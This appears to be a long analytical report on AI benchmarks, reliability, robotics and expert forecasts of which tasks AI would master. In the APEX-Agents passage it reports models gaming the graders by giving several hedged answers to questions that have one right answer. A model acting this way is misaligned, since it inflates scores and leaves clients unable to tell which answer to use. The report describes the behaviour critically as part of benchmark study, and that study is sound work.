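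Both success rates have risen quickly, from 23% and 13% in March. But OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers may have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, which would make the improvement look larger than it is, or they may now trust agents with harder tasks, which would make it look smaller.

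OpenAI measures whether agents complete tasks without help, and its figures include no human success rate. A separate survey offers a rough comparison: 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Agents still fail more than half of the tasks in several categories, but a researcher can run many at once and throw away bad attempts, so an agent can be more useful than a colleague without being as good at any particular task. The preference is therefore evidence that the model is useful, but only indirect evidence that it works at expert level.

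### Reliability

A professional has to get routine things right nearly every time. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the question, the average for those five fell to 86%. They were therefore unreliable on about one easy question in seven, which matters to a company that relies on a model daily.

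The drop may be larger on professional work. AA-AnalystAgent tests models on questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. IBTimes UK, citing OpenAI's figures, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts. If the model had the same chance of success on every question, and the attempts were independent, it would be right about 91% of the time on each attempt. It might equally be perfect on 62.5% of the questions and unreliable on the rest. The second pattern is easier to work with, because an employer could find out which questions not to give the model.

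Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers on their exam to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual skills such as counting and tracking, points to the same weakness. Eight models from different developers all failed the same 461 of its 2,876 items in each of three runs. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later, led outright on only 11 of 21 visual abilities.

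Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness". In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call a model jagged when it performs at expert level on hard tasks but fails at tasks most people find simple. Performance can also be uneven within a single game. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of games of the strategy game *Slay the Spire* at the basic setting but only 17% at the hardest. Top players win an estimated 85% at the hardest setting.

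Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is more impressed. He asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and his answer for Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost". His standard excludes physical work, dealing with people and most complete jobs, so his answer is compatible with the poor results on long projects. He also thinks the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors. That is harder to reconcile with *Humanity's First Exam*, where the best models still made simple errors, though rarely on any single try.

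### Physical work

Very little evidence compares robots with skilled workers. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted car parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is impressive for a robot outside the laboratory, but probably below expert level. At that rate, a robot sorting 1,000 parts a shift would fail on 40, and a practised worker presumably fails on far fewer.

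General-purpose language models can also control robots now. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Success in a simulation may not carry over to a real warehouse, where boxes tear and people get in the way.

Comparing general-purpose with specialised systems is more informative for this report's question. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-arm robot, Claude Fable 5.2 did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic says in its announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that the model also improved on robotics tasks it had not been explicitly trained on. A general model similarly overtook a specialised one in programming contests, but here Anthropic says that practice on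 the particular tasks was not the reason.

Estimates of breadth depend heavily on whether they include physical tasks. Suppose a list is half desk work and half physical work, and AI reaches expert level on 70% of the desk tasks and 2% of the physical ones. Its breadth across the whole list is 36%, but a study limited to desk work would report 70%. GDPval, AA-Briefcase and Epoch's test all leave out physical work, so applying their percentages to the whole O*NET list would greatly exaggerate what AI can do.

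## Why is it hard to choose benchmark tasks that stay difficult?

Forecasters want a list of tasks that today's AI fails and that later systems will master one after another, but such a list is hard to write. Many tasks can be solved with a trick or a year of practice, and some stay unsolved only because their instructions are faulty.

In March 2016, Grace asked her readers to suggest such tasks and described what she wanted. The tasks should come from all subfields of AI and range from nearly possible to very distant. Each should be close to an existing, fairly narrow project, so that researchers could think about it clearly, and should involve a specific technical problem, such as learning from a single example. Success should also come with a large change in the world, as replacing all drivers would.

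The criteria for choosing benchmark tasks conflict. Researchers hope to solve most tasks close to existing projects soon, so few of those tasks are decades away. Grace preferred winning a 5 km race on two legs to winning an interpretive dance-off, because the dance-off needs a broader mixture of skills. A reader asked whether she was rejecting the dance-off for being harder, when she had said she wanted some hard tasks. Importance also conflicts with narrowness. Replacing all drivers would change the world but involves far more than one technical problem, while assembling any LEGO set, another task on her list, is narrow but would change very little.

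A benchmark that developers use year after year needs tasks that stay hard once laboratories work on them. This mattered little for Grace, who needed tasks for a survey.

### Why tasks turn out easier than they look

Tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on, because developers can use the test's scoring rule as the grader in training. One of Grace's sample tasks was winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is precise, hard and close to existing research, which also made it good training material.

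Newer tests have the same problem. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of office work built by Mercor. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on each of 33 simulated projects, leaving an average of 166 files per project for a model to search. But 422 of the 480 tasks require only a message in reply, such as a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. A grader can easily check such answers, and a laboratory can train a model on thousands of similar questions.

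Difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a GPT-4-era essay from Second Thoughts, gives chess as an example. People seem to reason when they play chess, so early researchers took it as a test of reasoning, but a program can play well by searching through moves and scoring the positions. Self-driving cars had fallen well short of expectations, even though most adults can learn to drive. By the essay's account, only two of its proposed milestones seem to have no flaw: acing the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, and doing laundry in a stranger's house. Nearly everyone would find the Putnam harder. Yet AI systems have already earned perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, while there is little evidence about how well robots perform in ordinary homes.

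A system can also pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to show. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but Second Thoughts argues that it lacked the memory and reliable reasoning needed to practise law. The exam booklet contains every fact a candidate needs, whereas a lawyer has to find the facts. Similarly, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book by a simple program called Racter, probably found a publisher only because a computer had written it. One of Grace's readers suggested requiring an AI to write its bestseller anonymously, which would prevent it from succeeding for that reason.

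APEX-Agents had a similar problem. Its graders checked only whether an answer contained the right information. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report that in July they found models raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one right answer. Suppose a valuation depends on whether a bank uses the mean or the median of comparable companies, and an old email shows which one it uses. A model that never looks for the email would be marked right half the time if it guessed, and every time if it gave both figures, even though the client couldn't tell which figure to use.

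Published tasks can end up in training data, so that a model recalls an answer instead of working it out. One way to check for this is to write new tasks of the same kind, as Mercor did for BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online. According to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, GPT-6 Sol scored 89.4% on the original and 63.2% on the extended version. The new questions may simply be harder, so this drop alone is weak evidence that answers had leaked. Comparing two other models is more informative. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had almost the same score on the original, at 86.6% and 85.8%, but scored 73.0% and 48.2% on the extended version. The original therefore did not show a large difference between them, either because answers had leaked or because most of its questions had become too easy to separate good models.

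Even without a leak, developers have a reason to train their models on the kinds of question a benchmark contains, because they publish scores when they launch a model. They can also buy tasks for this training. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks from the network of experts that also writes its benchmarks. Such training may make a model better at the job as well as the test, so it isn't necessarily cheating, but the test score alone can't show whether the model has improved at the job.

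SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, had several of these problems. OpenAI found that scores increasingly reflected how much a model had trained on the software projects the tasks came from, according to Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. OpenAI also found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions, so those tasks would have seemed difficult however good the models became.

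### How picking hard tasks creates apparent progress

Benchmark writers often keep only the tasks that a current model fails. This makes the next model look better than it is. Suppose a writer tries 1,000 tasks on model A, which fails 200, and keeps those 200. Model B is just as able and also fails 200 of the 1,000, but only 100 of those are tasks that A failed. B therefore passes 100 of the 200 tasks kept.

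| Model | Score on all 1,000 tasks | Score on the 200 kept |
|---|---|---|
| A, used to pick the tasks | 80% | 0% |
| B, equally able, shares half of A's failures | 80% | 50% |
| C, slightly better: fails 150 tasks, 75 of them among those kept | 85% | 62.5% |

If A came out in January and B in June, the benchmark score would rise from 0% to 50% in five months without any progress. The size of the jump depends on how much the models' failures overlap. B would score 0% if it failed the same tasks as A, and 80% if its failures were unrelated to A's. Even A would probably improve on a second try, because it failed some tasks through bad luck. The same effect may have raised scores on *Humanity's First Exam*, which started from questions that some model had got wrong.

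APEX-Agents may be slightly biased against the models used to develop its tasks. Its writers tried their tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and revised them in response. Those three models scored about 18% on the finished benchmark, while Gemini 3 Flash, which is normally weaker than Gemini 3 Pro, came first with 24.0%. But Flash used about eight times as many tokens as Pro, and Grok 4, which the writers hadn't used either, scored only 15.2%. The revisions probably explain at most a few points of the gap.

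A forecaster can remove much of this error by ignoring the models used to pick the tasks and measuring progress only among later models. The remaining error is harder to remove. In the table, C scores 5 points higher than B on the full list but 12.5 points higher on the tasks kept, so progress still looks too fast.

### How long do benchmarks last?

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed. For a benchmark with n tasks, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

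noise = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

saturation index = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) / noise]²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between first and fifth place is small compared with the noise. It reached 0.7, which the researchers count as high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

A benchmark can have a high index even when AI fails most of its tasks. When APEX-Agents came out, the best model scored 24.0% and the fifth 18.3% on 480 tasks. These results give noise of about 12 points and an index of 0.81, which counts as highly saturated, even though every model failed at least three-quarters of the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues recognise this problem and call such cases stagnation, from which a benchmark can recover when better models arrive. But the formula can't distinguish a stagnant benchmark from a solved one, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling.

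The figure of 29 also depends on a judgement about noise. Using n in place of √n barely changed the order of the benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.92, but it moved more than four-fifths of them into a different one of the study's five categories. The study also found that benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated, but this follows partly from the formula, in which a larger n means less noise.

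Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. The researchers looked at each benchmark only once, so their data don't give a typical lifespan, but they do show that benchmarks often stop separating the best models within two years. Asking for written answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference to saturation. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which is some support for paying experts to write them.

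APEX-Agents shows how fast scores can rise, and how hard it is to compare them after a revision.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Measure | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Original, 480 tasks | Tasks finished | 24.0% |
| January | Original, 480 tasks | Criteria met | 39.5% |
| Early September | Original, 480 tasks | Criteria met | 56% in banking, 67% in consulting, 68% in law |
| 8 September | 1.1, 240 tasks | Tasks finished | 68.6% |
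| Late October | 1.1, 240 tasks | Tasks finished | 82.4% |

The 24% and 82% scores come from different versions of the test, so they are not directly comparable. For version 1.1, Mercor's experts audited the tasks three times and kept 80 for each of the three jobs. They added missing information to the project files so every question had one right answer. Mercor also repaired the software tools and introduced a new AI judge that gives no credit for hedged answers. Bennett and colleagues say the clearer tasks raised scores overall.

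Claude Fable 5.1's scores give a rough estimate of how much the revision raised the share of tasks finished. On the original version, it met 55.7% of the criteria in banking and 65.4% in consulting. It was outside the top three in law, so it met at most 66.5% there. Its average across the three was therefore at most 62.5%. A model can't finish a larger share of tasks than the average share of criteria it meets, so Fable 5.1 finished at most 62.5% of the original tasks, compared with 68.6% of the new ones. The revision added at least 6 points, and perhaps about 20 if the gap between criteria met and tasks finished was still as wide as in January.

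The models also made real progress. The best ones met far more of the original criteria in September than in January, though published answers and hedging may have helped. On version 1.1, the top score then rose by almost 14 points in about six weeks, to 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Mercor's *APEX newsletter*. The margins of error are about 4 to 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

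### How much work do benchmarks cover?

A benchmark that stays hard is of limited use for counting the kinds of work AI can do if most work has no benchmark. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the tasks in O*NET. Following Wang and colleagues (2026), it used a language model to tag each benchmark question with the O*NET tasks it corresponds to, and counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it.

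By that standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 5%. The covered tasks belong to 208 of 923 occupations. Coverage is best in computing and mathematics, where 29 of 36 occupations have at least one covered task, and much worse among healthcare practitioners, where only 12 of 89 do. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. This figure is approximate because it relies on durations that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated with a language model.

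Tasks are more likely to have a benchmark if they belong to an occupation with high total wages. For example, lawyers' tasks have many benchmark questions, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks have hardly any, although AI could affect both kinds of work about equally. A forecaster who generalises from existing benchmarks to all office work is therefore relying mainly on evidence from large, well-paid occupations.

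Mercor describes its results as provisional, and it sells benchmark tasks, so it benefits if people think more are needed. The list of 29 benchmarks is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is. Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks per job family, which understates coverage most in software. It left out saturated benchmarks, so some tasks that AI already does well may appear to have no test. These biases could change the 5% coverage figure considerably, but even a threefold undercount would leave 85% of the tasks uncovered.

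### What do the remedies give up?

The most obvious remedy is to make tasks longer and messier. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. For some fields, they sought tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time. Under30CEO reports that a model may work for up to eight hours, and that in a simulated private equity deal it must search about 2,000 files. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12% when the benchmark came out at the start of November 2026.

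Kan and colleagues report that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% by 26 November. Some of that rise may come from selection, since earlier models rarely solved these tasks. A low score can also reflect refusals as well as a lack of ability, because safety filters sometimes stop a model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology or AI alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra's filters were weaker than its predecessor's. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, leaving out those three fields moved the predecessor from third place to first in the original ranking.

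Long tasks are also expensive, so there are fewer of them. GDPx has about 19 per field, so a single task can move a field's score by about five points. One pass through the benchmark costs about $10,600 at the $51 per task that Tamindir gives for Opus 5.5. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law at first, so those scores were no more useful for ranking models than if nearly every model had passed. Kan and colleagues later gave partial credit in a second ranking to get more information from those fields.

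GDPx also deliberately leaves out some fields, including government, real estate and insurance. It predicts that AI revenue will be concentrated in a few fields where very capable models pay off. This narrower coverage is reasonable for comparing the best models, but it can't show how many occupations AI has mastered.

Keeping tasks private should at least stop answers from leaking. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 were private, so they could easily have missed a substantial benefit. Engineers can still train systems on similar tasks, and outsiders can't look for mistakes in the private ones. Mistakes are common even in careful work. When experts attempted a fifth of the original APEX-Agents tasks from scratch, this revealed minor problems in 10% of them.

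Replacing the tasks regularly deals with both leaks and saturation. SemiAnalysis plans to update GDPx every three to six months, according to Tamindir. But each replacement interrupts the series of comparable scores that a forecaster needs, as happened with APEX-Agents. Benchmark owners can link the old and new scores by running several of the same models on both versions, though old models are often withdrawn from sale.

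Tasks with no maximum score, such as reducing forecast error or making a program faster, always leave room for improvement. Ratings based on comparisons between models have no upper limit either, because a better model can always beat the current leader. But the leading models can still have similar ratings. On its version of GDPval, Artificial Analysis rates the top three within ten points of each other, which means the first would win only about 51% of comparisons with the third. These ratings also can't show which score counts as expert level unless professionals take part in the comparisons.

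Random sampling from real work is the best way to measure breadth, because nobody chooses the tasks for being hard, easy to score or lucrative. Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, partly follows this approach by using assignments from working professionals, though these are not necessarily a random sample. The best agents completed about one in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. According to Note's *Surprise upset*, program code does over 90% of the grading, which probably favours work with a clear right answer.

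Researchers have to sample tasks before AI completes the ones it can do. Second Thoughts considers the lists of requested improvements that many open-source software projects publish. Suppose 100 requests arrive each month and AI completes 60 of them immediately. The requests still open are the ones it couldn't do, so a model tested on them would score close to zero even though AI was completing most requests. One could instead count how many completed requests AI had handled alone, but that measures all the tools in use and can't be used to evaluate a new model. Sampling requests as they arrive would avoid both problems, though next year's sample would contain different work.

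A random sample of tasks is a poor way to rank leading models, because many of the tasks will be ones that every model passes or every model fails. But 400 tasks drawn at random from a full list would give the share that AI can do to within about five percentage points. Someone would have to grade every task drawn, though, including physical work and work that has no agreed standard yet.

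## How well have experts predicted which tasks AI would master?

In 2016, several hundred AI researchers forecast when AI would master 32 tasks. They were roughly right about how many it would master in ten years, but often wrong about which ones. They expected robots to fold laundry about 30 years before a program could match the best students in an undergraduate mathematics contest, but AI mastered the contest first. Later forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, even when forecasting only a year ahead.

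### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 they contacted, 352 replied in May and June 2016, so the ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that a top laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to.

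About half of the researchers gave the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI mastering a task, and the rest gave the chance of this within 10, 20 and 50 years. Between 24 and 52 researchers judged each task, so some medians are based on about a dozen answers.

Asking researchers for dates and asking them for percentages should produce the same forecasts, but it didn't. As Grace (2017) reports, the median researcher thought 28 of the 32 tasks more likely than not within ten years when giving dates, but only 16 when giving percentages. In the full results from AI Impacts, 15 of the 28 have a median of exactly ten years, and nine of the 16 have a median of exactly 50%. Without them, the totals fall to 13 and seven. Ten years and 50% are natural answers for people who aren't sure, so the headline numbers overstate the researchers' confidence.

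Asking for percentages usually made researchers more cautious, but not always. For the 15 tasks with a median date of exactly ten years away, researchers who gave percentages put the chance of AI managing the task within ten years below 50% for seven, at exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three. Researchers who gave dates expected an AI to write a good high-school history essay within seven years, while those who gave percentages put the chance at only 25% within ten.

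Nobody knew which wording produced more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues combined them. They fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's three answers and averaged the curves. On the averaged curves, AI had at least an even chance of mastering 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecasts even more. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but for automating every occupation the figure was 122 years. This gap makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation.

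Researchers also disagreed with each other. Those who studied in Asia expected machines to surpass people at all tasks in 30 years, while those who studied in North America expected it in 74 years. More senior or more frequently cited researchers did not give noticeably different dates. Grace concluded that the forecasts were not very reliable but better than nothing.

### The first scoring, in 2023

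Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, compared the forecasts with what AI could do in February 2023. He used only the answers given as dates, because the earliest deadline in the other version of the question was still three years away. A laboratory may need a year to complete a task that is already feasible, so he counted a task as feasible 5.5 years after the survey if somebody had publicly done it within 6.5 years.

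He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 tasks, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9.

To measure accuracy task by task, he used the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the forecast probability that AI would master a task, and o is 1 if AI did and 0 if not. A forecast of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if AI masters the task and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

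The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so their overall sense of pace was good. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random between tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, and his verdicts then break down as follows:

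| Forecast | Tasks | Reached by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| 50% | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| 90% | 1 | 1 (100%) |

The average score over all possible shuffles of these forecasts is about 0.27, so the shuffle that scored 0.31 was unlucky. A forecaster who knew nothing about individual tasks and gave each a 9 in 32 chance would have scored 0.22, only slightly worse than the researchers.

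The score also depends on a few debatable verdicts. Levermore marked beating professional testers at all Atari games as not reached, although in 2020 Agent57 had beaten the tester on all 57 games of the standard set. He also marked writing a high-school essay as not reached, three months after the release of ChatGPT. Changing those two verdicts would raise the score to 0.26, slightly worse than the score for answering 50% every time.

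### What happened in ten years?

The table shows 15 of the 32 tasks, including the four that researchers expected to take more than ten years under both wordings. One group of researchers gave the dates, and another gave the chances as percentages. The evidence on new theorems comes from Planned Obsolescence (2026), the blog of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

| Task | Even chance by | Chance by 2026 | Position in late 2026 | Evidence |
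|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | Reached | Levermore's verdict; programs beat top professionals in 2017 and 2019 |
| Beat the best players at new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 90% | Unclear | Not reached by 2023, and leading laboratories have shown little interest |
| Beat the best *StarCraft 2* players half the time, from a video of the screen | 2021 | 70% | Unclear | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but received game data instead of video |
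| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | Late 2021 | 55% | Probably not | Robots fold clothes in company demonstrations, but these don't establish that they match shop staff |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2023 | 25% | Reached | Models now match professionals on many harder documents |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 50% | Reached on the standard 57 | Agent57, in 2020 |
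| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | 65% | Reached | Levermore's verdict |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2026 | 50% | Reached | Levermore's verdict |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2026 | 30% | Probably reached | A humanoid robot's half-marathon in Beijing in April 2026 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 57.5% | Probably not | Robots have built small brick models, which is far from any set |
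| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2026 | 27.5% | Unclear | A largely AI-made song topped a country download chart in 2025, which takes far fewer sales |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one parallel text | 2036 | 20% | Unclear | Models have learned to translate a rare language, but from a grammar book |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 1% | Unclear | No well-known case, and sales depend on more than the writing |
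| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 5% | Reached | DeepSeek's model scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 problems; the best student scored 90 |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 5% | Mostly reached | AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions in mid-2026, but people often chose the questions |

The race is the only physical task in the table that AI has probably mastered. The robot, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, which no person has done. It ran in a separate lane from the human runners, so the event did not quite match the race the survey described.

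Forecasts of feasibility are hard to check, as *Angry Birds* and *StarCraft* show. Researchers rated *Angry Birds* the easiest task. A leading laboratory could perhaps have mastered it years ago, but beating people at the game brings little money or prestige. DeepMind stopped developing AlphaStar, its *StarCraft* system, after 2019. Both forecasts may therefore have been right, even though nobody has demonstrated either task. The LEGO forecast is also still open in a narrow sense, because a laboratory has until mid-2027 to demonstrate a task that was feasible in mid-2026.

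The researchers predicted the total quite well. Levermore's ten tasks and five more from the table (the essay, Atari, the race, the Putnam and the theorems) bring the number AI can do to 15. AI can probably also do some of the tasks that he marked as not reached and that the table leaves out, such as translating as well as an amateur fluent in both languages. The median probabilities for all 32 tasks add up to about 13, and the combined forecast gave 20 tasks at least an even chance. The true number is probably close to the range of 13 to 20.

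The researchers did much worse at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. AI has mastered, or probably mastered, eight of the tasks in the table, and probably hasn't mastered two, laundry and LEGO. Pairing each of the eight with each of the two gives 16 pairs. The researchers gave the mastered task a higher chance for 2026 in only four of them, while random guessing would get about eight right. This exaggerates their failure somewhat, because the table includes the most extreme forecasts and both of the unmastered tasks are robot tasks. But their forecasts for mathematics were very far off. AI matched the best Putnam entrants about 25 years earlier than the median forecast, and began to settle open research questions about 40 years earlier than forecast.

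Levermore noticed part of this pattern in 2023, when AI was ahead of the forecasts in writing and programming but behind them in games and robotics. One likely reason is that researchers judged difficulty partly by how hard people find a task. But a computer can easily practise mathematics and check many of its answers, while a laundry robot has to handle cloth that falls differently each time.

### Later surveys

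Two years after the first survey, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked directly what share of all paid human tasks AI could do as well as a typical human. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete answers. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of these tasks, and would be able to do 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028.

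Respondents also gave separate forecasts for narrow systems working together and for one broadly capable system. The median respondent gave an even chance that narrow systems would together cover 90% of tasks within 25 years, and that a single system would do so within 32.5 years. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years. The expectation that a single system would lag by only a few years looks reasonable so far, since general-purpose models have already overtaken specialised systems in several fields.

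The forecast of 60% by 2028 will be hard to score, because nobody has listed all paid tasks and tested AI on a representative sample. Even the estimate for 2018 is uncertain. If long projects and physical tasks make up a large share of paid tasks, 60% by 2028 looks too high. The answers are also not quite consistent, since the median respondent expected 60% after ten years but gave only an even chance of reaching 50% by then.

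*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had. The largest survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), took place in the autumn of 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. It collected answers from 2,778 researchers about 39 tasks, with around 250 answers for each. The tasks included all 32 from the 2016 survey, even any that AI might already have mastered.

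Respondents again gave most tasks at least an even chance within ten years, among them laundry folding, which by the median date from 2016 should already have been possible. The paper names six tasks that they expected to take longer, although it also gives the number as four:

| Task | Years until an even chance, from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a good machine learning paper | 12 |
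| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a good machine learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward. The forecast for solving a problem of this kind was 2050. Respondents had moved the forecast for top theorems from 2059 in the combined 2016 results to 2045, which was still almost 20 years too late.

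Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for AI surpassing people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Forecasts for the 32 individual tasks included in both years moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The wording of the question still affected the answers. Respondents who gave dates expected AI to surpass people at every task in 17 years, while those who gave percentages expected it to take 34. The combined forecast for automating every occupation was 2116, nearly 70 years after the forecast for every task.

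### A panel that answers repeatedly

These surveys usually asked new people each time, which makes it hard to see who changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month or so. Its members include AI researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

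In its eighth round, in April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AI would be able to do a broad range of tasks. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as human labour (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree by 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

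The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. When that is included, the chance of agreement is 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so it reaches 50% between those years.

In the same round, experts made a much shorter-term forecast that AI nearly reached before the survey closed. Panel members predicted how long a software task the best AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and the median member of the public predicted 3 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

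The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* shows the same bias in an earlier tournament. It covers 38 questions from 2022 whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. They were about equally accurate overall, so knowing more about AI gave the experts no clear advantage over people who are simply good at forecasting. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public.

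AI systems may soon forecast better than either group. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the institute found that they matched superforecasters in July 2026, and that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in September. Those contests cover many subjects and mostly short periods, so they don't show that AI can predict its own progress over ten years.

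### The dispute over the panel's scenarios

One of the panel's questions, which drew heavy criticism, was whether a description of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress would fit best by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do roughly half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, write a song as good as a major label's, and plan and book a family holiday. Household robots can load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people.

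In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that the slow scenario was already close to AGI, so respondents who expected little progress had no suitable answer, and that calling so much progress "slow" might have raised everyone's expectations. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. He added that other questions in the panel covered a wider range of outcomes, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

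Murphy's reply covers the missing option but not the labels' possible influence. To measure that influence, the institute would have to give some respondents a different set of scenarios and compare the answers. The slow scenario looks less extreme now than in 2025, at least for software. OpenAI's agents, for example, already complete about a third of the company's research tasks of roughly that length.

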